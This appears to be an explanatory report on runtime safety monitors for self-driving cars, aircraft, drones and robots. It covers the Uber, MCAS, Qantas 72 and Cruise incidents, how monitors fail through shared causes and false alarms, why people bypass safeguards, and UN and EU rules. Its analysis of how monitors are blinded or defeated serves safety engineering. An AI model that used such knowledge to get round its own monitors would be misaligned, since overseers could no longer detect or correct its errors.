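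The car was roughly 22 metres from the woman when the one-second delay started. Steady braking at 7 metres per second squared couldn't have stopped it in time, but would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20. The real reduction would have been smaller, since brakes take time to reach full force and Uber limited how quickly the software could apply them. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are common. It criticised Uber for combining the delay with a ban on braking just to make a crash less severe, which removed layers of protection.

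Volvo had also equipped the car with a system that warns of a collision and brakes automatically, including for pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17, and the car hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which favours Volvo. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

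The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing factors: Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

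The crash therefore involved incorrect perception, rules that didn't account for someone crossing there, and a late response. The sensors tracked the woman until the impact, so missing measurements weren't the problem. The car was also within its operating conditions. Uber allowed testing at night and at up to 45 mph, so a monitor that checked only those limits would have detected nothing unusual.

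A review before the crash might have found the faulty rule by comparing the software's assumptions with Uber's operator training. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw people do this. Uber also had video of its operators but rarely checked it, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

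Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changes, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the one-second delay. It also changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes, so that both systems could run together. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

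### What if the controller and the monitor fail together?

Uber's emergency check depended on the same tracking software as the rest of the driving system, so the mistakes that affected the car's route also delayed its emergency response. A monitor that shares failures with the system it checks can be much less useful than expected from its error rate alone.

Imagine a primary controller that makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and a monitor that misses one error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the rate of unprotected errors is:

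1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 per million hours

Now suppose that 5% of the controller's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as glare in a camera they share. Those errors occur 50 times per million hours (0.05 × 1/1,000 per hour). The monitor still misses one in 1,000 of the other 95%, which adds 0.95. The total is about 51 per million hours, roughly 50 times the earlier rate. A fleet of 500 drones that each fly 2,000 hours a year would have about 51 unprotected errors a year instead of one.

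More generally, if r is the controller's error rate, m is the share of ordinary errors that the monitor misses, and c is the share of errors that blind both, the rate is:

r × [c + (1 − c) × m]

In this example, making the monitor ten times better at detecting ordinary errors would reduce the total only from 50.95 to about 50.1 per million hours. Cutting the share of errors that blind both from 5% to 0.5% would reduce it to about 6. A second monitor that uses the same camera would hardly help if glare blinds it too.

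It's hard to measure c by waiting for failures. By the rule of three, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 controller errors with no shared failure to show with 95% confidence that c is below 0.1%. At one error per 1,000 hours, that takes three million hours of operation. Engineers can produce errors faster in simulation, but only from causes they have thought to include, so they also need to look for shared causes in the design.

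### What does independence require?

Two programs that run on separate processors aren't independent if they use the same camera. Dirt on the lens, glare or a loose cable can affect both. A second camera beside the first keeps one dirty lens from affecting both programs, but darkness and fog will still affect both cameras. A sensor that works differently, such as radar, is less likely to fail for the same reasons.

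A monitor with its own sensors can still miss a violation if it was trained on the same data as the controller. If that data contains nobody pushing a bicycle, both may fail to recognise such a person. Networks trained independently can also make the same mistake if the same team labelled their images or left the same situations out of both datasets. The controller and monitor can also share a wrong map, an inaccurate clock or a mistaken assumption about how people behave.

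He and Schumann's runway monitor relies on the neural network it is supposed to check. Its rule against drifting to the right uses the network's estimates of the aircraft's position and heading. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, the monitor detects no violation. The monitor also receives satellite navigation data that could expose the mistake, but nobody has verified that data to the standard the safety components need.

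The same system also has two networks. The one that performs better overall fails if dirt covers certain parts of the image, so when dirt appears in any of those parts, the monitor switches to the other, which is less sensitive to dirt. This diversity is useful, but neither network can detect the runway if dirt covers the whole lens.

A monitor can also gain independence by performing a simpler task than the controller. In Tempe, the driving software tried to identify the woman before predicting her path. A separate monitor could have tracked solid objects without identifying them and checked whether any were moving into the car's lane. Such a monitor might brake unnecessarily for a drifting plastic bag, and it would still need a sensor that could detect a person at night.

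### Can software detect unfamiliar inputs?

Learned software often performs worse on inputs unlike its training data, so engineers have developed monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs, a method called out-of-distribution detection. Dario and colleagues distinguish this method from checking the operating conditions and from looking for signs of an error inside the model. An input can pass one check and fail another. Only about 64% of the 12,212 images in the runway training set met the stated limits on the aircraft's position and angle. Before the researchers removed the rest, an image could have been familiar to the network but outside its operating conditions.

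One monitor for unfamiliar inputs measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, visual detail and number of edges. If any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it. This method takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it could miss a strange object in an image of ordinary brightness and detail.

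NASA's system uses similar checks for brightness, blur and dirt, along with a rule that the aircraft may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. He and Schumann derived that rule from their tests, but it still allows half an hour of operation after performance starts to drop at 2 p.m. The time of day is also a poor substitute for detecting the shadow itself, because the shadow's position also depends on the season and the direction of the runway. The rule might fail in winter or at another airport, even if it works in the original simulation.

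Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, measured how well such monitors predict when software will miss a person. They ran a widely used object detector on 2,693 everyday photographs, and it found 64.3% of the 10,777 people in them. They then added monitors that rejected suspicious images, each set to a 5% false alarm rate, and measured how many people the detector found in the remaining images.

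| Monitor | People found in accepted everyday photographs | Average over six sets of unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs | 65.1–65.5% | 29.8–32.8% |
| Their monitor, trained on the detector's successes and failures | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On everyday photographs, the standard methods separated safe images from unsafe ones little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.54. The detector often missed people in images that resembled its training data, and a test of unfamiliarity is poorly suited to catching those errors. A network may also handle an unfamiliar image correctly, in which case rejecting the image interrupts the machine unnecessarily.

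Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor compares the detector's internal activity with the output of DINO, a general vision model that other researchers trained separately. DINO added little by itself. A standard method that used only DINO's output reached 65.2%, and one that also learned from labelled failures reached 69.1%. The big improvement came from combining those labels with information from both the detector and DINO.

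The detector still missed about 15% of the people in the images this monitor accepted, and a robot would need a fallback action for the images the monitor rejected. On the unusual images, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the improvement was only about five percentage points. The detailed results contradict the claim in Zimmermann and colleagues' conclusion that the method also reaches 85% on unfamiliar images. Two of the standard methods did better on sketches, probably because the unfamiliar style was what made the detector fail on those images.

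Monitors have also missed failures in tests on robots. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), five detectors of unfamiliar inputs predicted the failures of a vision-language-action model with a balanced accuracy of 0.54 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. *RoboMonitor* (2026), which tracks a task's progress, detected 15 of 18 failures on a real robot, but that test covered only one packing task.

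Some changes are too gradual to show up in any single input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, recommends looking for shifts across many inputs as well as for unusual individual inputs. If a drone's lens slowly clouds over, each image may look enough like the last to pass the monitor's check, but a reviewer comparing this month's images with last year's could see the difference immediately.

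## When does an intervention cause harm or get switched off?

A monitor that misses a violation leaves the machine about as dangerous as it would be with no monitor. An enforcement layer can also control the motors and brakes, so if its data or its rule is wrong, it can cause an accident on a machine that was working normally.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The deadliest example is MCAS, a software function on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger and further forward than on earlier 737s, which made it handle differently when the nose was high. Boeing therefore added MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too large. It acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

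On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators traced the error to a faulty calibration during an earlier repair. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

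Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. A different Lion Air crew did this on the same aircraft the day before the first crash, and landed safely. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved corrected software for MCAS in November 2020. The software compares both sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls.

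### Qantas flight 72

A second sensor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Airbus A330 has three units that measure the angle of attack, and its flight computers compare their readings before using them to protect the aircraft from stalling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) final report, describes how one faulty unit still caused the nose to pitch down on a Qantas flight from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008.

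The unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. It was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another. When mislabelled, an altitude of about 37,000 feet became an angle of attack of just over 50 degrees.

The computers normally used the average reading from the first two units. If either unit's reading differed greatly from the other two, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This removed nearly all spikes, but if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could treat it as valid data.

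The command to pitch down came two minutes after the fault began. It lasted less than two seconds, but the movement threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told pilots to switch off any unit that showed signs of this fault. Airbus's permanent correction, described in ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), removed the 1.2-second hold, added checks on whether the three values agree, and made the computers reject an erratic unit for the rest of the flight. The US Department of Transportation published a rule requiring operators to install new software in all three main flight computers on each aircraft.

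The same fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December, and the crew followed the new instructions without further trouble. This is only weak evidence that the instructions worked, because the fault had also appeared in 2006, before the instructions existed, without causing a pitch-down.

Testing would have been unlikely to reveal the flaw by chance. The ATSB found only this one case in over 28 million flight hours, a rate that certification rules accept for an event of this severity. The unit's self-tests also missed the error because they weren't designed to detect this kind.

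### The Cruise robotaxi

The third case involved a rule about what to do after a crash. When a robotaxi made by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, detected a collision, it either pulled over out of traffic or stayed where it was. According to Cruise's explanation, published by NHTSA (2023), the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which also hit her. The Cruise vehicle stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the vehicle tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

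In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Cruise acknowledged that pulling over could increase the risk of injury. The company recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. The Associated Press reported that the updated cars would stay still in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). NHTSA recorded that Cruise had already updated its supervised test cars and would update the driverless ones before they returned to service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless service had resumed, so there was little chance to see whether the new rule worked.

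Pulling over was dangerous here because the software hadn't established that nobody was under the car. It is a sensible response to many minor collisions, but staying still is a better default after hitting something unidentified because it requires less information.

An operator's report may also leave out facts a reviewer needs. In 2024 Cruise admitted that its first report to NHTSA about the incident had left out the dragging.

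### Why isn't stopping always safe?

Staying still would have been safer for the Cruise vehicle, but it would be the wrong choice on a railway crossing. Stopping can also make some machines fall. Older robot safety standards assume an arm bolted to the floor, whereas a robot on two legs needs its motors to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that humanoid robots should be able to slow down, change route or pause instead of making a full emergency stop by default.

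*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Automation World, considers what an industrial robot should do if it loses its authorisation mid-action. Stopping halfway can create new risks, so engineers should define and approve exit states in advance, each specifying the condition the machine should end up in and a safe way to reach it.

Some factories already partly define how equipment should behave when it is interrupted. PackML and ISA-88, two standards for controlling industrial processes, define states such as "held", "stopped" and "aborted", and many valves move to a set position when the power fails. But Gill-Lakhowal advises checking whether these states and positions cover every action the robot can take.

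Withdrawn authorisation is also different from a fault. If the police close an area while the delivery drone is flying over it, the drone may still have a full battery and working motors, so it has more options than a drone that is breaking down. An action can also be safe without being authorised. For example, the drone might be able to land safely in an empty school playground that the operator may have no permission to use.

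The drone and the warehouse arm could have these exit states.

| Exit state | Drone above a crowd | Arm holding a heavy box |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the action | Fly on to the far side | Put the box on the conveyor, if the way is clear |
| Pause | Hover while the battery lasts | Hold the box still and keep the gripper on |
| Back out | Return the way it came | Retrace the last movement, for example to free a trapped hand |
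| Go somewhere safe | Fly to a landing place already on its map | Lower the box slowly onto the nearest clear surface |
| Cut the power | Only if every other option is worse, because the drone would fall on people | Only if the brakes hold the arm and the gripper keeps its grip without power |

The best choice depends on when the drone loses authorisation. Suppose this happens 40 metres into crossing a 100-metre-wide crowd at 15 metres per second. If the drone flies on, it clears the crowd in 4 seconds. If it turns back, braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 3 seconds and carries it another 22.5 metres over the crowd. Accelerating at the same rate and flying back takes almost 6 seconds more. In this example, turning back is quicker only if the drone loses authorisation in the first 5 metres of the crossing.

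A drone that flies on briefly continues an action it no longer has permission for. Somebody therefore has to approve that exit beforehand, and the record should show who did. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends recording how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the motors and what authority the machine had throughout the action.

If the arm's gripper holds boxes by suction, cutting all power might lock the arm's joints and drop the box. Keeping the suction on avoids this, but the arm shouldn't lower the box if a worker is underneath.

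To test the exits, Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the machine's response with the approved plan. Random tests can miss brief moments. If the arm swings the box over a walkway for 0.4 seconds of an 8-second cycle, engineers would need 59 random tests for a 95% chance of hitting that moment at least once, so it makes sense to aim some tests at it deliberately.

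### How often will a false alarm stop the machine?

Even a well-chosen exit carries some risk, so it matters how often the machine uses one for no reason. A check that raises a false alarm only once in 10,000 times sounds reliable. But a monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it would produce:

36,000 × 1/10,000 = 3.6 false alarms per hour

To limit false alarms to one per 1,000 hours, the chance of one at each check can be no more than:

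1 / (36,000 × 1,000) ≈ 0.000000028

That is about 3 in 100 million. A fleet of 500 drones that each fly 2,000 hours a year would still have 1,000 false alarms a year. If each caused an emergency landing, and one landing in 500 injured one person, enforcement would injure two people a year. It would have to prevent more than two injuries a year to be worthwhile. At 3.6 false alarms per flight hour, the same fleet would make 3.6 million unnecessary landings a year and injure about 7,200 people.

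These figures assume that the checks are independent, but the same glare might cause 20 false alarms in a row. If every false alarm came in a group of 20, the rate of 3.6 an hour would mean one interruption about every five and a half hours. That would be less annoying, but errors that occur together are harder to filter out.

### What do voting and persistence tests cost?

A persistence test acts only if several checks in a row detect danger. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 1 in 100 million. Voting compares several sensors instead. If two of three sensors must detect danger to trigger the fallback action, and each has the same false alarm rate, the chance of a false trigger is about 3 in 100 million per check, because there are three possible pairs.

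The table shows the results for a drone that makes ten checks a second and flies at 15 metres a second. The voting results are based on the assumption that the slowest sensor sends 20 readings a second, so the monitor may wait up to 0.05 seconds for that sensor's next reading.

| Test | False alarms if errors are independent | Added delay | Extra distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading from one sensor | 3.6 per hour | None | None |
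| Two readings in a row | One per 2,800 hours | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| Three readings in a row | One per 28 million hours | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| Two of three sensors | One per 930 hours | Up to 0.05 s | Up to 0.75 m |

If a machine waits for a second reading before it stops, engineers have to enlarge its safety margin. For the warehouse arm, a wait of 0.1 seconds would add 0.26 metres to the distance at which it must start braking. A larger margin can cause more unnecessary stops, because workers will enter it more often.

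The excellent result in the third row isn't believable because it assumes that errors are independent. Half a second of glare corrupts five checks in a row, so requiring three in a row doesn't help. The spikes on Qantas flight 72 defeated the 1.2-second hold because of their timing, which would have been almost impossible under that assumption.

Voting among sensors has a similar weakness, because two faulty sensors can agree with each other and outvote one that works. A US airworthiness directive in the Federal Register (2015) describes an Airbus A321 on which two angle-of-attack probes became blocked during a climb. The stall protection activated, but the crew regained control and landed safely. According to the directive, in the worst case the computers would keep lowering the nose even if the pilot pulled the control stick all the way back.

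The directive covered the larger A330 and A340, which used the same systems. If the nose kept dropping, crews had to turn off two of the three air data units, which makes the computers disable the protection. The FAA estimated that adding this procedure to the flight manual would cost $85 per aircraft. This interim remedy wouldn't work on an autonomous drone, which has no pilot to recognise the problem and fly without the protection.

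Designers can reduce the risk of waiting by making the drone respond in stages. It could begin to slow gently after one alarm and commit to landing only after the third. If the first alarm is false, the drone loses a little speed and continues. But this helps only if slowing down is safe, which it might not be with another drone close behind.

### Why do people switch protection off?

If the arm had 3.6 nuisance activations an hour and a worker needed two minutes to restart it each time, it would lose almost an hour of an eight-hour shift. Night-shift workers with a target to meet would have a strong reason to override the scanner, and after a week without an accident the override might seem harmless.

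People often bypass safeguards on industrial machines. In a 2006 study, HVBG, then the association of Germany's workplace accident insurers, estimated that more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed permanently or occasionally. It attributed about a quarter of the accidents at those machines to bypassing. The figures are old and rest largely on the judgement of safety specialists, so they may not match the rate for modern robots. False alarms are one reason for bypassing, but people also bypass guards that work correctly if they make it slow or impossible to set up a machine or clear a jam.

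The *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig is a more direct example of the effect of false alarms. After the explosion that killed 11 workers in April 2010, the rig's chief electronics technician told investigators that for about a year the general alarm had been set not to sound automatically. He said managers didn't want false alarms to wake the crew at 3 a.m. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting followed accepted maritime practice and that the crew could sound the alarm by hand.

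People can also leave an alarm on but stop taking it seriously. With the failure detector in the earlier warehouse example, staff would receive 65 alarms a day, of which 49 would be false. Someone who has already checked 40 correctly packed boxes will probably look less carefully at the next one.

Punishing staff for bypassing a safety device may encourage them to hide it. It's usually better to remove their reason for doing so, for example by giving technicians an official mode in which the arm moves slowly while they clear a jam. If an override is sometimes necessary, the machine can log it and cancel it at the end of the shift, so nobody has to remember to restore the protection. Designers can also delay intervention until a competent operator would already have acted, as they did for the F-16's ground-collision system. That works when the machine can recover quickly and reliably, but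 it leaves little room for error.

### What if two monitors disagree?

Monitors that each work correctly can still issue conflicting commands. If the delivery drone is flying low beside a building at the edge of its permitted area, one monitor might command a climb while another commands a descent to avoid a helicopter. Engineers sometimes deal with these conflicts by switching one system off, as Uber and Volvo did with the automatic brakes on the car that crashed in Tempe.

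NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) ranks the monitors instead. It has separate monitors for dangers such as hitting the ground, hitting another aircraft and leaving a permitted area, and another part selects a place for a forced landing. Hook and Skoog, who describe EVAA in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, prefer several simple monitors to one that handles everything, partly because a fault in one is less likely to affect the rest.

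When a monitor detects a danger, it requests a manoeuvre and reports the consequence of not carrying it out. A component called the Moral Compass selects the request with the most serious consequence, using rules that determine when safety should come before the mission and when protecting people should come before saving the aircraft. A drone with a failing motor might therefore ditch in a river instead of trying to reach a runway across a crowded park. Another component then translates the selected request into commands for an ordinary autopilot.

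Ranking determines which request the system follows but, as with other designs that use separate monitors, it may miss a single manoeuvre that would deal with both dangers. Ranking by consequence also ignores how likely each outcome is. If one monitor predicts a 1% chance of a fatal collision and another predicts that the drone will certainly hit a parked car, a system that considers only the worst possible outcome will always follow the first. Engineers would need to include probabilities, which are often hard to estimate for rare events.

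A false alarm from the top-ranked monitor is particularly dangerous because it overrides every correct warning from the monitors ranked below it. EVAA has an integrity manager that checks the health of the system and whether its data are consistent. A second switch determines what the aircraft should do when system integrity degrades, so that the safety monitors can still work in an emergency. Hook and Skoog planned to use the system on an unmanned aircraft with a wingspan of nearly 15 feet, but they give no test results for conflicts between monitors.

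## What do current laws and standards require?

The main new rules for automated vehicles, robots and drones mostly regulate the company that makes or operates the machine. They require evidence before release, records during operation and reviews afterwards, but contain few rules on what a runtime enforcement mechanism must block. Most of them don't apply yet. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

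| Rules | Duties while the machine runs | Duties before release and afterwards | Who checks | What can happen on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | Drive at least as well as a competent, careful person; fall back to a safer state; record data | Safety case, audited safety management, monitoring and reporting | An approval authority, or each country's own system | The vehicle falls back; the authority can refuse approval |
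| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Record events; withstand faults and attacks | Risk management, testing, monitoring after sale | The provider, sometimes an outside body, and public authorities | Corrective action, fines, withdrawal or recall |
| EU Machinery Regulation | AI requirements still to come | AI requirements still to come | The manufacturer, sometimes an outside body, and public authorities | The manufacturer can't lawfully sell a machine that doesn't comply |
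| US Part 108 for drones (proposed) | Identify itself; detect and avoid aircraft; stay under a height limit | Approval of the flying area, training, records | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with security checks by another agency | The FAA can refuse to approve the area |

### What do the UN rules on automated driving require?

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two sets of requirements for automated driving. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without such approvals, like the United States. The EU and 11 countries, including the United States, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, voted for the Global Technical Regulation, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according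 to the forum's session reports as reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Neither vote changed the law immediately. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) formally notified countries that No. 185 was still a draft and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, and even then a country can choose not to apply it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month. The Global Technical Regulation is a text for countries to write into their own law. The US representative said in January that the country planned to publish the draft for public comment.

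Both sets of rules depend heavily on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. For example, a manufacturer might support a claim that its vehicle stops for school buses with simulations of buses on different roads, track tests with a real bus, and records of supervised drives. The UN rules require all three kinds of evidence for the system as a whole, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible.

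The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Auditors check this system, which matters because a safety case can go out of date. Waymo's school bus problem began with a software release, so tests of the previous version would have been poor evidence about the new one. An auditor could ask which claims the company retests after each release, and whether anyone can delay a release that fails.

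UNECE's draft global regulation on automated driving systems requires a vehicle to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). No monitor on the vehicle can check that standard directly, because it depends on what a good driver would have done and on how often accidents happen across a fleet.

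Even a large fleet takes a long time to show that it is as safe as competent drivers. Suppose competent drivers cause one accident of a certain kind per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without such an accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. At two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in late 2025, that would take almost three years, and the software would have changed many times by then. So manufacturers need other evidence before release, and regulators need data afterwards.

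According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a Japanese representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes them easier to apply to different designs, but two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. Officials have drafted guidance to make decisions more consistent, although it adds no new obligations.

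### What must an automated vehicle do when something goes wrong?

The clearest runtime requirement is for a fallback. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, distinguishes two kinds of automated driving system. One kind can ask a person to take over, but must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", meaning a safe and controlled state. The other kind is designed to drive without anyone to take over.

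This is runtime enforcement, because the vehicle has to act without waiting for a reviewer. But the duty doesn't specify which state is safest. The Cruise robotaxi, for example, dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Under the new approach, the manufacturer would have to explain in its safety case how the vehicle chooses between pulling over and staying still, and what it does if it can't tell whether someone is underneath.

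A vehicle must also carry a data storage system that records data around safety-related events. Investigators could use these records to reconstruct a crash or a failed handover. The records might be less useful for a mistake that doesn't disrupt the drive. A car that wrongly drives past a school bus may not brake hard, hit anything or request help, so whether the recorder saves the relevant data depends on which events trigger it.

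The duty to monitor and report performance could reveal such mistakes if the manufacturer looks for them. But a manufacturer that relies on its software's own classifications would miss any case where the software mistook a stopped school bus for an ordinary parked vehicle. In Austin, the cameras on the school buses didn't depend on those classifications.

Officials are still working on some basic definitions, including whether animals count as "other road users", as the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed. According to a May 2026 session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the experts noted that the draft already covered animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether the proposed definition would require vehicles to respond to insects. They postponed the decision. The working group has another three years to develop the rules.

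### When do the EU's AI rules start to apply?

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as remotely identifying people from their faces. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under another EU law, or a safety component of one.

These duties were to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also changed how the AI Act applies to machinery.

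| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices; new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

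A company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This saves manufacturers from reassessing products that haven't changed, but gives them a reason to avoid major improvements. If a developer retrains its software every month, it may be hard to decide which update counts as a significant change.

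### What does the AI Act require of a high-risk system?

The insulin device in Mavračić's argument for runtime governance is a useful example because EU medical device law remains closely linked to the AI Act. If the device's AI counts as high-risk, its provider will have several duties. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the relevant articles as amended.

The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must test the device before sale against limits it set in advance. Risk management continues throughout the device's life, with "regular systematic review and updating", but the article sets no interval for these reviews. The provider's instructions must state how often the device needs maintenance, so in practice the provider chooses at least part of the inspection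 schedule.

The device must be able to record events automatically for as long as it is in use. The records must help people identify dangerous situations, follow the device's performance after sale and monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and the database searched, only for systems that identify people remotely. Providers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant. For the insulin device, a log of doses would be much more useful if it also recorded the glucose readings, any doses the device withheld and the software version.

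The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and any changes the provider planned at the time of the first assessment. A provider could therefore plan an update to the dosing software in advance, along with its tests. An update outside that plan could require a new assessment.

After a device is sold, its provider has to monitor how it performs. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan, and the Commission will publish a voluntary one instead. Providers can therefore design plans that suit their products, but reviewers may find it harder to compare providers that measure different things.

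### Who audits the provider?

Some providers need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Springlex's *Annex VII Conformity based on an assessment of the quality management system* gives the title of the relevant procedure, which covers the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The body therefore examines how the provider designs and tests its AI as well as the finished product.

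Not every provider of a high-risk system will need such an assessment. The Omnibus explains that if the law for a product lets the manufacturer rely on official standards instead, that option remains when the product contains high-risk AI.

There could also be too few organisations qualified to assess high-risk AI. Those that already assess products such as medical devices can, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin. These organisations can apply for full authorisation under the AI Act at any time, but a provider that waits until mid-2028 may have difficulty finding an authorised one.

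Public authorities can investigate a system after sale and order corrective action, impose fines, or have the system withdrawn or recalled. The EU's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises some systems built on general-purpose AI models. If a company refuses an inspection or withholds information, the AI Office can charge it a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover, which is up to €50,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €365 million. The penalty gives the company a reason to cooperate, but it can't stop a device from delivering a dangerous dose.

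### Does the AI Act require a runtime blocker?

The AI Act's articles on risk management, record-keeping and robustness contain no general requirement for high-risk systems to have a mechanism that automatically blocks dangerous actions. These systems must be as resilient as possible to faults and errors, and technical redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans". This wording allows a provider to use a backup controller but doesn't require one.

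The Omnibus lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among several possible ways to stop image generators from producing sexual images of people without their consent, along with measures such as filtering content and training models to refuse. The passage is not about robots, and it doesn't require every image generator to use a guardrail.

The Act could still make a blocker necessary for a particular machine. If a provider can't remove a risk through design, it must use adequate control measures where appropriate, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. An insulin device that could give a fatal dose with nothing to stop it would be hard to justify. Its risks would create the duty to limit the dose, and the provider would have to show that the limit works.

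### Which rules apply to the warehouse arm?

Before the Omnibus, a manufacturer of a robot arm with high-risk AI faced both the AI Act's requirements and the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces the EU's machinery directive. The Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. These must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

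EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, the manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. It will have one main set of rules, with similar protection against AI risks once the new requirements apply. From January 2027 until then, the arm still has to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements. Before the EU published the final text, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised that, until official standards exist, manufacturers should base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology. For the arm, those standards include ISO 10218, so a duty to stop near a worker is more likely to come from ordinary machine safety rules than from the AI Act.

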